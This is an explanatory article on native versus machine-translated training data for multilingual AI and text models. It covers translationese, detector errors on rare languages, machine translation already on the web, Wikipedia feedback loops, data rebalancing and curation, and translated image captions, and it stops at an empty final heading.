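# Translated and native-language training data for multilingual AI, and their effect on low-resource languages

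## Languages, training data and translation

A multilingual AI model answers questions, writes text, or matches pictures with descriptions in many languages. It learns each language from examples, chiefly text and captioned images that people have put on the web. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but about 90% of the text in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, is in twenty of them, as Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) report in *BYOL*.

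Developers who want a model to work in languages other than English often machine-translate English training data. This produces a lot of text quickly, but the text reflects what English speakers chose to write about, and its wording follows English too closely. How much this matters depends on the language, the kind of model and how people use it.

### How models learn from text and captions

A text model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text from a large corpus and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then calculates the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is large when the model confidently predicts the wrong token. The program adjusts the model's parameters,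 the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the loss a little smaller. After billions of repetitions, the model reproduces the regularities of its corpus, including spelling, grammar, facts and phrasing, so it will seldom produce an idiom that is rare in the corpus.

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer requests. Instruction tuning, a later stage, trains it to respond to users, using example requests and answers. Before instruction tuning, developers can add continued pretraining, which trains the model further on a new corpus, such as a small one in a single language. Zamir and colleagues did this with a multilingual model for Māori and for Chichewa, a language of Malawi. They used web text in the target language, text machine-translated from English, and some English to preserve what the model had already learned. For instruction tuning, they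 again combined examples in the target language with translated ones.

Models that connect pictures with language learn from image-text pairs, which are images with captions or other text describing them. Captions gathered from the web come mainly from alt text, the description of an image that a web page's author puts in the page's code. The best-known design is CLIP, which OpenAI researchers trained on 400 million pairs and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and another turns a text into a list of the same length. At each training step, the model receives a batch of N pairs and computes how similar every image's list is to every text's list. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N wrong ones. Radford and colleagues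 used a batch size of 32,768, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. Models trained this way are called CLIP-type models. Because they give matching images and texts similar lists, a user can search a photo collection by typing a description.

What a caption mentions determines which features of a picture CLIP links to words. English also influenced which pictures CLIP was trained on. Its makers collected image-caption pairs using 500,000 search terms, and the core of that list was every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia.

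### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, speech or labelled data (examples with the right answer attached) to train on, however many people speak it. A small language is one with few speakers, and the two categories overlap less than one might expect. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) reports that Dutch had 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, while Somali had 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles. Javanese has tens of millions of speakers and Icelandic a few hundred thousand, but a large web corpus contains about 140 million words of Javanese and 1.7 billion of Icelandic, according to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026).

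Researchers use the term "low-resource" loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a close reading of 150 papers, found no agreed definition. Some researchers pointed to missing data, and others to poverty and politics, a shortage of speakers, experts or devices, or communities' lack of influence over the technology. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) lists papers that applied the label even to Chinese, Japanese and Dutch. It argues that material already exists for languages with millions of speakers, and that researchers should gather it. That criticism is fair for Dutch, but it fits less well for some other languages. Researchers quoted in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* describe communities that would share their data if someone could pay for the work, and elders who know their language best but have the least access to computers.

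Later work often uses the six classes that Joshi and colleagues drew up. They measured labelled data by the number of datasets in two research catalogues, and unlabelled data by the number of Wikipedia pages. The table gives the classes' names and counts, with descriptions based on the plainer summary in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022).

| Class | Name | Data available | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
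|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Almost none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Lao |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
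| 4 | Underdogs | Much unlabelled text, less labelled data | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | Winners | Abundant data of both kinds | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

Classes 0 to 2, which researchers commonly group as low-resource, account for 2.3 billion speakers. *MLAIRE* (2026), a method for evaluating multilingual search, still uses this grouping, with class 3 as mid-resource and classes 4 and 5 as high-resource. But the scheme is dated, and it counts each dataset as one unit regardless of size. Zamir and colleagues instead propose four tiers based on the number of words in a cleaned web corpus: extreme-low up to 5 million words, low up to 2 billion, mid up to 100 billion, and high above that. Icelandic has a lot of data for its population, but by Kunz's figures it still falls just short of the mid tier.

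### Native data, translated data and the cases between

Native data are text or captions that speakers compose in the language. Translated data are text or captions that a machine or a person translates from another language, usually English. Suppose a photographer in Addis Ababa photographs a woman pouring coffee from a black clay pot into small cups without handles, and an Amharic speaker captions the picture, in Amharic, "Almaz pours the abol from the jebena." The jebena is the pot, and the abol is the first of the three rounds in which Ethiopians traditionally serve coffee. This caption is native data because the speaker decided what to mention and how to put it.

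An English-speaking visitor posts the same photograph with the caption "A woman pouring coffee from a black jug", and a machine translates the caption into Amharic. The result is translated data, as it would be if a professional translator had done the work. Even if the Amharic is faultless, a model trained on it will not learn from it that this pot is called a jebena or that the coffee is served in rounds.

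Many datasets fall between translated and native data. For example, a speaker may correct a machine translation, which translators call post-editing. She changes "jug" to "jebena" and fixes the word order, so the wording is now partly hers. The caption still leaves out the abol because the visitor left it out. It is still translated data, though of better quality. If she had set the draft aside and described the picture herself, she would have produced native data.

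Sometimes a model also writes the English source text. For example, an image-captioning model describes a photograph from Addis Ababa as "A woman in a white dress pours a dark liquid into cups on a tray", and a second system translates the sentence into Amharic. A catalogue could list the photograph and caption as local material, but the caption is still translated data. Even a perfect translation would preserve the vague phrase "dark liquid", which came from the captioning model.

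A single training example can combine a translated question with a native-language answer. For example, a dataset builder translates the English question "What is the woman pouring?" into Amharic, and an Amharic speaker replies in her own words that it is the abol, the first round of coffee, and that two more rounds will follow. The question still limits what she talks about, since nobody asked her who the guests were or why there was fresh grass on the floor. Careful dataset builders record the origins of the question and the answer separately.

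Machines also edit text written by people, the reverse of post-editing. Zamir and colleagues had a language model rewrite their Chichewa and Māori web text to make it clearer and fuller, so much of the phrasing came from the model, though speakers supplied the subject matter. Web text rarely comes with a record of how it was produced. Much of what crawlers collect in low-resource languages is already machine translation, as Kunz points out, so a corpus may not be native even if its builder did not translate it.

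### Translationese

Translationese is the set of systematic traits that distinguish translated text from text originally written in the same language. The Swedish linguist Martin Gellerstam brought the word into use with his essay *Translationese in Swedish novels translated from English* (Gellerstam, 1986), which compared word frequencies in novels written in Swedish and novels translated into Swedish.

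His classic example is the translation of phrases such as "a silly thing happened". A translator can write *en fånig sak hände*, which follows the English word for word, but Swedes more naturally write *något fånigt hände*, "something silly happened". The literal version is correct Swedish but appears more often in translations than in original Swedish. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) describes further traits. English requires an article in "I am a translator", and translators carry it over into Swedish, where it does not belong. The problem is most visible in idioms. A machine translated "I had an old bone to pick with you" into a Swedish sentence about choosing a bone, whereas a Swede would speak of having an unplucked goose with someone.

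These traits need not mean that a translation is bad. *Found in Translation* (2017) restates Gellerstam's point statistically, saying that certain features occur at different rates in translations and originals, even when each sentence is acceptable. Some of these differences have little to do with the source language. Translators tend to simplify complex structures, state what the original only implied, and keep to standard usage. Other differences are interference, meaning features carried over from the source language. Interference is regular enough for a classifier to identify a translated text's source language, so researchers speak of "dialects" of translationese.

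Machine translation has generally made the problem worse by narrowing vocabulary and word forms, though language models do better than the earlier specialised systems. Kunz and colleagues had OPUS-MT, one of those earlier systems, and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, translate 600 sentences from film and television subtitles. A Swedish speaker wrote an idiomatic version of each sentence. A second speaker judged GPT-5's version as good as the human one in about 40% of cases and better in 6%. The annotators had deliberately picked sentences that OPUS-MT translated poorly, so these figures probably understate GPT-5's performance on ordinary text.

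Better translation reduces translationese, but it cannot restore what the source left out. The Amharic caption translated from the visitor's English could sound natural and still not mention the abol, because the English didn't mention it.

### Cross-lingual transfer and the curse of multilinguality

Cross-lingual transfer lets a model use what it learned from data in one language when it works in another, so its performance in a low-resource language does not depend only on data in that language. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) pretrained the model XLM-R on text in 100 languages. They then trained it on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on the same task in other languages. In Swahili, it scored 15.7 points higher than earlier models of its type.

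Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured how much training on one language helps with another, across 38 languages. For example, a model trained only on Swedish might reach a certain loss after 42 billion tokens. A model trained half on Swedish and half on Norwegian would need 84 billion to reach the same loss if the Norwegian contributed nothing, fewer if it helped, and more if it interfered. Languages with a common script or family helped each other most, and English was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 languages. Urdu and Pashto gained from none of the others. Researchers disagree somewhat about how much language family matters. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found English as useful as Russian for training on Slavic languages until the helper language made up more than half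 the data. Above that share, Russian was slightly more useful, and the two together worked best.

Training one model of fixed size on more languages can also reduce its performance on each language, which Conneau and colleagues call the curse of multilinguality. In their experiments, accuracy improved as they went from 7 languages to 15, particularly for low-resource ones, and then declined. It was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. A wider model removed the loss at 30 languages but not at 100. *Babel-ImageNet* (2023) reports a similar trade-off in CLIP-type models, where the versions that did better in low-resource languages did worse in high-resource ones.

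Newer experiments make the curse look milder. Longpre and colleagues fitted the loss in each language to the formula

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

where K is the number of languages, N the size of the model, D the number of training tokens in that language, and L∞ the loss that no amount of training removes. They found φ = 0.11, which means that each added language takes up a little of the model's capacity, and ψ = −0.04, which means that each language needs slightly less data of its own. To cover four times as many languages without loss, a builder needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total, or 32% fewer per language. The calculation assumes equal amounts of text in every language and ignores the repetition of scarce text, and low-resource languages are where both assumptions fail.

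Foroutan and colleagues increased the number of training languages for a 3-billion-parameter model from 25 to 400, and its loss in English was the same with 400 as with 25. But they kept English at 40% of the training data, so the result is reassuring for English and weaker evidence about the languages that shared the other 60%. They attribute the "curse of multilinguality", the drop in performance as a model covers more languages, more to limited capacity and noisy data in low-resource languages than to the number of languages itself.

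### Two aims that conflict

Transfer works best when a model represents the same thing in the same way in every language, but speakers may want the model to reflect their own culture. In *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey*, Manea and Libovický (2025) reviewed 33 models and 23 benchmarks (standard tests) and found a tension between two goals, which developers rarely state. Language neutrality means treating the same content, such as a picture of a dog or the Eiffel Tower, alike in every language. Cultural awareness means adapting to the speakers' own context. For example, Westerners associate dogs with loyalty, but calling someone a dog may be an insult in Arabic or Chinese. Similarly, "a family meal" may make an American user think of turkey and pie and a Japanese user think of miso soup.

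Translated captions suit the first aim because they attach the same statement to the same picture in each language. The second requires material that speakers chose themselves, such as the caption with the jebena. Manea and Libovický note that the second aim carries a risk, because a model that always shows a region through its traditional customs turns a culture into a stereotype. For example, a model that always showed coffee in Addis Ababa with a jebena would omit the espresso machines that are also used there.

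Testing involves the same conflict. XNLI, the test used for the XLM-R accuracy figures, consists of English items translated into 14 languages. Scores are directly comparable because every language gets the same questions, but those questions may have little to do with what speakers of those languages write or see. Native-authored tests, which speakers write in their own language, avoid this problem, but their scores are not directly comparable, since a lower score in one language may only mean that its questions were harder. Two-thirds of the benchmarks in the survey use translation. MaRVL, a reasoning test, and XM3600, a captioning test, instead pair images from different regions with text by local speakers.

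## Finding out how much usable text a language has

Before collecting or translating text, a dataset builder needs to know how much already exists in the language. Several organisations publish counts, but software produces nearly all of them, and its errors are worst for the languages with the least text. A builder who trusts the counts without checking them can end up with a corpus that is mostly in a neighbouring language or mostly machine translation.

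### How coverage thins

Common Crawl runs a language detector over the pages it collects. *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025) lists the resulting shares for 35 languages in the September 2025 crawl. English is not among them, but *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2025) reports that about 40% of the documents in 96 crawls from 2013 to 2024 were in English. The FineWeb2 corpus consists of filtered Common Crawl text in languages other than English. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev et al., 2025) describes a European academic project's corpus, which includes English and draws on the Internet Archive as well as Common Crawl.

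| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Words in FineWeb2 | Tokens in HPLT 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 40% | left out by design | 16 trillion |
| Russian | 6.1% | 589 billion | – |
| Norwegian | 0.32% | 32.5 billion | 52 billion |
| Catalan | 0.17% | 8.3 billion | 22 billion |
| Basque | 0.031% | 712 million | 3.2 billion |
| Welsh | 0.0094% | 523 million | – |
| Greenlandic | 0.0009% | not among the 80 largest | – |

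A dash means that the overview of HPLT 3.0 gives no count for that language. In a crawl of two billion pages, these shares come to about 120 million pages in Russian and 18,000 in Greenlandic. As with Javanese and Icelandic, the number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of text. FineWeb2 contains 240 million words of Amharic, less than half its total for Welsh, which has far fewer speakers.

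Searching a second archive helps a little. HPLT 3.0 has about twice as much Basque as FineWeb2 when both are counted with the same tokenizer, but its makers had to process 7.2 petabytes of web archives to get it, and there is still 5,000 times as much English as Basque. Word counts and token counts are not interchangeable, since a Basque word takes about two tokens.

A language can also be missing from the statistics because the detector has no label for it. Common Crawl's detector, CLD2, recognises 160 languages. Vaughan lists 42 languages whose entries need checking by a speaker, and CLD2 has no label for seven of them, including Achinese and Buginese, which millions of people in Indonesia speak. The share of text in these languages is unknown rather than zero. Common Crawl has asked speakers to submit addresses of websites in their languages, and 67 people had contributed more than 4,700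 by September 2025.

### What a count of languages includes

A large corpus can cover many languages but contain little text in most of them. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 pairs of a language and a script, so a language written in two scripts counts twice. Of these pairs, 1,226 have more than 100 documents, 474 have more than 1,000, and 203 have at least 10,000. Some have fewer than 20. Similarly, *DCAD-2000* (2025) reports 2,282 languages, of which 155 are high- or medium-resource.

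In FineWeb2, documents in Swahili or Amharic average around 500 words, so 10,000 documents contain roughly 5 million words, the upper limit of Zamir and colleagues' "extreme-low" tier. By this measure, about 200 languages, or 3% of the world's total, are above that tier.

The text in the remaining languages also comes from very few sources. Penedo and colleagues found that in 1,320 of the 1,868 pairs, or about 70%, more than half the documents came from Bible or Wikipedia sites. Most of this was Bible text. Oepen and colleagues found up to 25 languages in HPLT 3.0, many of them African, in which more than half the documents came from biblical websites.

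This is a serious limitation for a builder looking for native data, because the Bible is itself a translation. It is also a poor sample of how people write to each other. The words for "shepherd" and "prophet" appear much more often than those for "bus" and "invoice", and a model trained on such a corpus will learn the sentence patterns of a translated religious text. The corpus may still be useful, because the text is usually careful, speakers have often revised it over decades, and it may be the only long text from which a model can learn the language's spelling and grammar.

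The Bible dominates partly because other text is scarce on the web, but Penedo and colleagues give another reason. Developers need text they already know to be in a language to train a detector for it, and for many languages the only clean sample is a Bible translation. A detector trained on scripture will recognise scripture more easily than a forum post in informal spelling, so some everyday text in these languages may exist online without reaching the corpora.

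### Why detectors fail on rare languages

Most language detectors that are fast enough for the whole web learn from labelled samples which short sequences of characters are typical of each language. Given a new page, the detector returns the most likely language and a confidence score, and the corpus builder keeps the page if the score exceeds a threshold. Even a detector that makes very few errors can produce a mostly wrong corpus for a rare language, because the pages mislabelled as that language can outnumber the pages actually written in it.

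Suppose 1 page in 100,000 is in the language the builder wants, which is close to the reported share of Greenlandic. A collection of 10 million pages then contains 100 pages in that language. The detector finds 95% of them, or 95 pages. It also wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 of the other 9,999,900 pages, or about 1,000. The corpus then has about 1,095 pages, of which about 9% are in the right language.

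In general, if π is the language's true share of the pages, r the proportion of its pages that the detector finds, and f the proportion of other pages that it wrongly accepts, the proportion of accepted pages that are right, called precision, is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The same error rates give a precision of 99.8% for Japanese, which makes up 5.2% of pages, and 99.99% on a test with equal numbers of pages in and outside the target language. A developer who tests the detector this way will not notice the problem. To reach 90% precision on the rare language, the detector could wrongly accept only about one page in 950,000, roughly a hundredth of its error rate in the example.

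These mistakes also distort the coverage statistics. The detector in the example would report the rare language at about 0.011% of the web, which is eleven times its true share and slightly more than the figure Vaughan lists for Welsh. Greenlandic's reported share is so low that CLD2 must mislabel other text as Greenlandic less often than this, and the language's long, distinctive words probably help.

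Real errors are spread less evenly over the web than those in the example. They come mostly from closely related languages and from pages with hardly any language in them, such as lists of product codes. Low-resource languages closely related to a larger one are therefore affected most. Penedo and colleagues note that text from the larger language sometimes makes up more than 90% of the smaller one's corpus.

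### What speakers found when they read the corpora

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) made the problem widely known with *Quality at a Glance*, an audit of multilingual datasets that others had crawled from the web. People read samples of the text and found little or nothing usable in some of the low-resource corpora. Developers have since replaced most of those datasets, so the audit is now mainly of historical interest, but it made reading a sample the standard check.

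Detectors have improved since then. GlotLID, which was used to build FineWeb2, has labels for 1,880 languages, distinguishes scripts, and includes special labels for common kinds of noise, so a page of garbled symbols no longer has to be labeled as a language. *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus that GlotLID's developers built with it, reports an audit of 653 languages chosen at random. The share of text in the right language averaged 93%, with a median of 100%.

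Penedo and colleagues also set a separate confidence threshold for each language instead of using one for all. Each threshold was one standard deviation below the language's median confidence score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. Arabic and Russian did best with thresholds above 0.8, and Swahili with one of about 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of the pages the detector had labelled as Swahili.

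They then added a filter for low-resource languages. For each language they compiled a list of words that are common in it and rare elsewhere, and dropped documents that contained none of them. For some languages the list was too short to filter reliably. Nigerian Pidgin shares so much vocabulary with English that the filter discarded genuine pages, so they kept any page whose web address contained a term such as "pidgin" or "naija".

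To check the filter, native speakers read 2,000 documents labeled as each of three languages. Filtering raised precision, the share of documents actually in the labeled language, from 69% to 95% for Bavarian and from 2% to 27% for Gilaki, a language of northern Iran. Only 42 of the 2,000 documents labeled as Gilaki were in Gilaki, and the filter kept 40 of them along with about 107 in other languages. For Moroccan Arabic, precision rose only from 2% to 4%, because the detector's training data represented the language badly.

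FineWeb2 lists 844 million words of Moroccan Arabic, more than it lists for Basque or Welsh. If only 4% of that text is actually Moroccan Arabic, the real amount is about 35 million words. A developer who relied on the published count would think there was about 24 times as much text as there is, and a model trained on the corpus would learn very little Moroccan Arabic.

These results are compatible with the good average in *GlotCC*. Penedo and colleagues checked 1,900 languages with their word lists and found that in about two-thirds of them, more than 90% of documents contained at least one characteristic word. Detection now works for most languages, and failures are concentrated among those with a close relative or poor training samples. A builder can therefore learn little about a particular language from an average over hundreds.

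A missing label can still ruin a corpus in a language with plenty of text. For HPLT 3.0, native or fluent speakers inspected an average of 348 documents in each of 23 languages. They estimated that 66% to 75% of the "Bosnian" documents were in another language, mostly Serbian. The detector had a label for Serbian in Cyrillic script but not in Latin script, so it labelled most of the Latin-script pages as Bosnian and some as Croatian. Speakers of Bosnian and Serbian understand each other easily, so this error is less harmful than the one in Gilaki, but a developer who wants a specifically Bosnian model cannot use the data. In the Asturian sample, 19% to 31% of the documents were also in the wrong language, many of them in Spanish.

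Developers can now compare detectors on more realistic material using *CommonLID* (2026), a test that Common Crawl prepared with language communities from web text in 109 languages. The test does not replace reading a sample of the corpus, which takes little effort. If only 9% of a corpus is in the right language, a speaker who reads 50 random documents will find about four or five in that language and see the problem within an afternoon.

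Speakers are less reliable at judging whether text is natural. The annotators who inspected HPLT 3.0 also marked text that read unnaturally, including obvious machine translation. One Czech annotator marked 34% of documents as unnatural, while another marked 1%.

### Machine translation that is already on the web

Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, avoided this difficulty by looking at how many languages a sentence appears in across the web. If it appears in many, a machine probably translated it, because a person who pays for a translation usually needs only one or two languages, whereas a website owner who uses free machine translation can publish in thirty.

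Thompson and colleagues started from an existing collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs from Common Crawl. The collection's makers had used a model called LASER to turn sentences in all languages into lists of numbers, and had matched sentences whose lists were close. Thompson's team joined these pairs into sets, so if an English sentence matched both a Spanish one and a Portuguese one, all three went into the same set. After removing duplicates, they had 2.2 billion sets containing 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

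Next they scored the translations with CometQE, a program that estimates translation quality without a reference translation. The average score was 74.5 for sentences that existed in two languages and 68.3 for those that existed in eight or more. Scores fell in all eight translation directions they tested, and sentence length did not explain the drop. They concluded that machines had produced most of the translations of sentences that existed in many languages.

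The sentences also varied with the size of the set. English sentences averaged 104 characters in sets of two and 60 in sets of eight or more. Linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by topic, and the share classed as "conversation and opinion" rose from 22.5% in sets of two to 40.1% in sets of eight or more. When the researchers looked up a sample of these sentences online, most came from undemanding articles on subjects such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. They suspect that publishers produce such articles in English to earn advertising revenue, then machine-translate them to earn more. If so, low-resource languages receive the least valuable part of the English web, with added translation errors.

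The paper's best-known figure is 57.1%, and people often repeat it as the share of the web that is machine-translated. It is actually the share of sentences in sets of three or more languages, out of all sentences that have at least one translation. Sentences without a translation are not in the calculation at all:

| Languages in the set | Sentences (billions) | Share of the 6.38 billion |
|---|---|---|
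| 2 | 2.74 | 42.9% |
| 3–4 | 1.90 | 29.7% |
| 5–7 | 1.00 | 15.7% |
| 8 or more | 0.75 | 11.7% |

The last three rows add up to 57.1%. Only 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had any translation, so at most 17.5% of all French sentences belong to sets of three or more languages. Some of these are French originals, and human translators produced some of the rest.

The problem is worse in low-resource languages, but the evidence is less direct. For the ten languages with the most data, a translated sentence appeared in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten with the least. Thompson and colleagues infer that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text in low-resource languages. However, they could calculate the proportion of sentences with a translation for only 54 of their 90 languages, leaving out the 36 with the least data. All eight of their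 quality comparisons involved English, German, French, Japanese or Chinese. LASER also tends to rate machine translations as closer matches than human ones, so the collection may contain too many machine translations.

The ParaCrawl team's experience with another collection of translated web text supports this inference. They said that in low-resource languages, simple rules for removing the output of website translation plug-ins eliminated most of the text they had gathered. The crawls date from 2017 to 2020, and translation services have since added many languages, so the share of machine-translated text has probably grown. Languages that no service supported at the time would have had very little of it.

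Corpus builders can also use sets of matching sentences as a filter, discarding any sentence that has counterparts in many other languages, even if it reads well. This method misses machine translations that appear in only one language, and it would also discard the Bible because it has been translated into so many languages.

### Small Wikipedias and the feedback loop

The smallest Wikipedia editions are often unreliable sources of clean text, although Wikipedia is usually the first place AI developers look for it in a low-resource language. Anyone can create an article by pasting in a machine translation, and an edition with few active editors who speak the language may have nobody to correct it.

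The Greenlandic Wikipedia is the best-known case. In September 2025, *MIT Technology Review* reported that Kenneth Wehr, who had taken over running it, found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all of its articles, many with machine translation. At his request, Wikipedia's language committee agreed to close the edition. Closing it prevents new articles but does not remove the old ones from corpora that already contain them.

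Such articles cause disproportionate harm because developers give Wikipedia extra weight. Thompson and colleagues point out that developers often repeat books and Wikipedia articles several times during training. Wikipedia also influences which other pages enter a corpus. Penedo and colleagues required every document to contain at least two of its language's most common words, which they took from that language's Wikipedia. They also used Wikipedia to set several thresholds for text quality. Some Wikipedias contained so much English that English words ended up on the list of common words, and the researchers had to correct for this. Bad Wikipedia articles can therefore cause a filter to accept bad pages and reject good ones.

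The result is a loop. A translation system that handles Greenlandic poorly produces a faulty article, and someone publishes it. A crawler collects the article, and the language detector accepts it because the words look Greenlandic. The developers of the next translation system train on it, both as Greenlandic text and as a supposed translation of the English original. The new system learns some of the old one's errors, and people use it to write more articles. In a large language, millions of pages by native writers outweigh these errors, but a crawl may contain perhaps 18,000 pages of Greenlandic, so a few hundred bad articles could be a noticeable part of a model's training data in that language. There is good evidence for each step, but it is harder to say how much the loop lowers translation quality overall, since better systems and filters work against it.

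### Rebalancing and the cost of repetition

Even a clean corpus has to compete with much larger ones when a single model learns many languages. If developers sampled text in proportion to its amount, the model would almost never see the small languages. They usually choose the share p_i of language i with the formula

p_i = n_i^α / Σ_j n_j^α

where n_i is the number of tokens available in the language and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 1, every language gets its natural share, and with α = 0, all languages get equal shares. Conneau and colleagues used 0.3 for XLM-R.

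If one language has 1,000 billion tokens and another has 1 billion, the small language's natural share is about 0.1%. With α = 0.3, the large language has a weight of 1,000^0.3 ≈ 7.94 and the small one has a weight of 1, so the small one's share rises to 1/8.94, or about 11%. In a training run of 100 billion tokens, about 11 billion would come from the small language, so the model would read the same 1 billion tokens about 11 times. In a run ten times as long, the model would read them more than 110 times.

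With the HPLT 3.0 figures, α = 0.3 would give English 93% of the training tokens and Basque 7%. A training run of 1 trillion tokens on these two languages would then repeat the whole Basque corpus about 22 times.

Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that a model could train on the same text about four times with almost no loss compared with new text. Each further pass added less, and eventually extra passes added nothing. In the example with 1,000 billion and 1 billion tokens, limiting the smaller language to four passes in a 100-billion-token run would mean giving it a 4% share, which corresponds to α ≈ 0.46. Their experiments used mainly English, so four passes is a reasonable starting point for another language, but not a measured limit.

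Too many passes over the same text lead to overfitting, where the model memorises particular documents and does worse on new text. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study by the data company DatologyAI, notes that sampling by this kind of formula often causes overfitting in low-resource languages. One remedy, UniMax, limits how many times training repeats any language's text and divides the remaining tokens among the other languages.

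Oepen and colleagues may have run into this problem when they trained a separate model for each of nine languages on 100 billion tokens, repeating the text where a language had less. For Basque and Galician, this meant more than 30 passes over the HPLT 3.0 text. They found tests on which the models improved steadily during training for the other seven languages, but found no such tests for Basque or Galician and dropped both from the comparison. They suggest that the tests may have been too difficult. Repetition could also have contributed, but the experiment cannot separate the two possible causes.

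Repetition can even help if the builder chooses the documents well. Penedo and colleagues counted the copies of each document in their corpus before removing duplicates. Documents with one copy or a great many failed their quality filters more often than those in between. They then repeated documents up to ten times, giving the most repetitions to those whose copy counts had the highest pass rates. Average scores rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian, Thai and Turkish. All six languages have billions of words to choose from, so the result does not show that a language with a few million words would benefit.

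### How far quality can replace quantity

DatologyAI tested how much models gain from better data when the number of tokens stays the same. It trained models with 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. The company compared ordinary web text with text it had curated by filtering with models, selecting varied documents and having a model rephrase some of them. Other developers had already cleaned the ordinary text, which came from FineWeb2 and a similar English corpus.

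Curating only the English half raised scores in the other language in 12 of the 13 cases, all but Bengali, by 3.9% on average. When the researchers also curated the other half, with methods adapted to each language, the improvement over the ordinary text was 16.9%. Better data in the other language also raised English scores by 1.2%. These are relative gains, so a 16.9% improvement takes a score of 40 to about 47.

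They also tried adding machine translations from English. Translations of randomly chosen documents barely helped, but translations of documents selected by a quality filter raised scores by 5.1%. Most of the articles that Thompson and colleagues traced would fail such a filter, which suggests that part of the damage machine translation does on the web comes from the choice of source text.

*ÜberWeb* concludes that the curse of multilinguality comes from correctable faults in the data rather than from a lack of capacity in the model. The experiments support this only in part, because each model in them learned two languages, which hardly tests what happens with a hundred. In a larger run of 1 trillion tokens, all 13 languages together made up about 8% of the tokens, and the models matched or beat several competitors that used four to ten times as much computation. DatologyAI sells data curation,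 so it has an interest in the result, though Foroutan and colleagues had also named noisy data as one of the causes.

For low-resource languages, the main difficulty is that curation discards text. The smallest corpus in the study, Hindi, had 25 billion tokens, about eight times as many as Basque has in HPLT 3.0. A builder with that much text can discard half and still avoid heavy repetition. Even in Spanish, which has 658 billion tokens, Oepen and colleagues found that selecting higher-rated documents helped only up to a point. A model trained on the worst-rated documents did clearly worse, but one trained only on the best-rated did no better than one trained on a random sample, perhaps because the best-rated documents were too similar to each other.

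Size is also an unreliable guide because a smaller corpus can produce better models than a larger one. When Oepen and colleagues trained models on each of four multilingual corpora, the best scores came from models trained on MADLAD-400, an older collection with about a fifth as much non-English text as HPLT 3.0. They could not explain this and called for further study.

A builder with 20 million words will gain more from removing text in the wrong language and obvious machine translation than from ranking the rest by quality. Discarding wrong-language text does no harm, because it teaches the model nothing about the target language. But discarding a clumsy, genuine blog post may remove the only example of how people write about its subject.

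## Why makers of image-text datasets translate English captions

Captioned images are scarcer than text in most languages. A dataset maker who has collected several million words of Amharic may still find very few photographs with Amharic captions. Researchers can download several large sets of images with English captions, so dataset makers usually use one of these and machine-translate the captions.

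### From English captions to a trained model

Dataset makers usually start from COCO, which has 123,000 photographs, or Flickr30K, which has 31,000. Annotators wrote five English captions for each photograph. Conceptual Captions has 3.3 million images, with captions collected from web pages.

A program then translates each caption, normally from the text alone, which may not make clear which meaning of a word is intended. Manea and Libovický give the example of the English word "rock", which is *Felsen* in German if it means a rock formation and *Stein* if it means a stone. The photograph would show which translation is right.

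Next, the builder removes or repairs bad translations. In *TowerVision*, Viveiros, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) scored each translated caption with CometKiwi, a quality estimator similar to CometQE, and kept the 367,779 captions that scored at least 0.85. When a dataset covers a single language, people can check all of it. In *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Instruction Tuning for Romanian Vision–Language Models*, Dima, Smădu and Cercel (2025) had native speakers proofread the almost 160,000 captions in a Romanian version of Flickr30K.

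Finally, the builder attaches the translations to the original images and trains the model. For *NLLB-CLIP*, Visheratin (2023) trained a CLIP-type model on 106,246 images, each with a caption in 201 languages. Each pass over the data used one randomly chosen caption per image, so each language supplied about 450 captions per pass. Visheratin got the best results by freezing the part that processes images and training the part that processes text. The list of numbers for each photograph then stays fixed, and the text part is trained to match it for captions in all 201 languages. An Amharic caption and an English caption of the same photograph therefore end up with similar lists, even if the two never appear together in training.

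### What builders gain by translating

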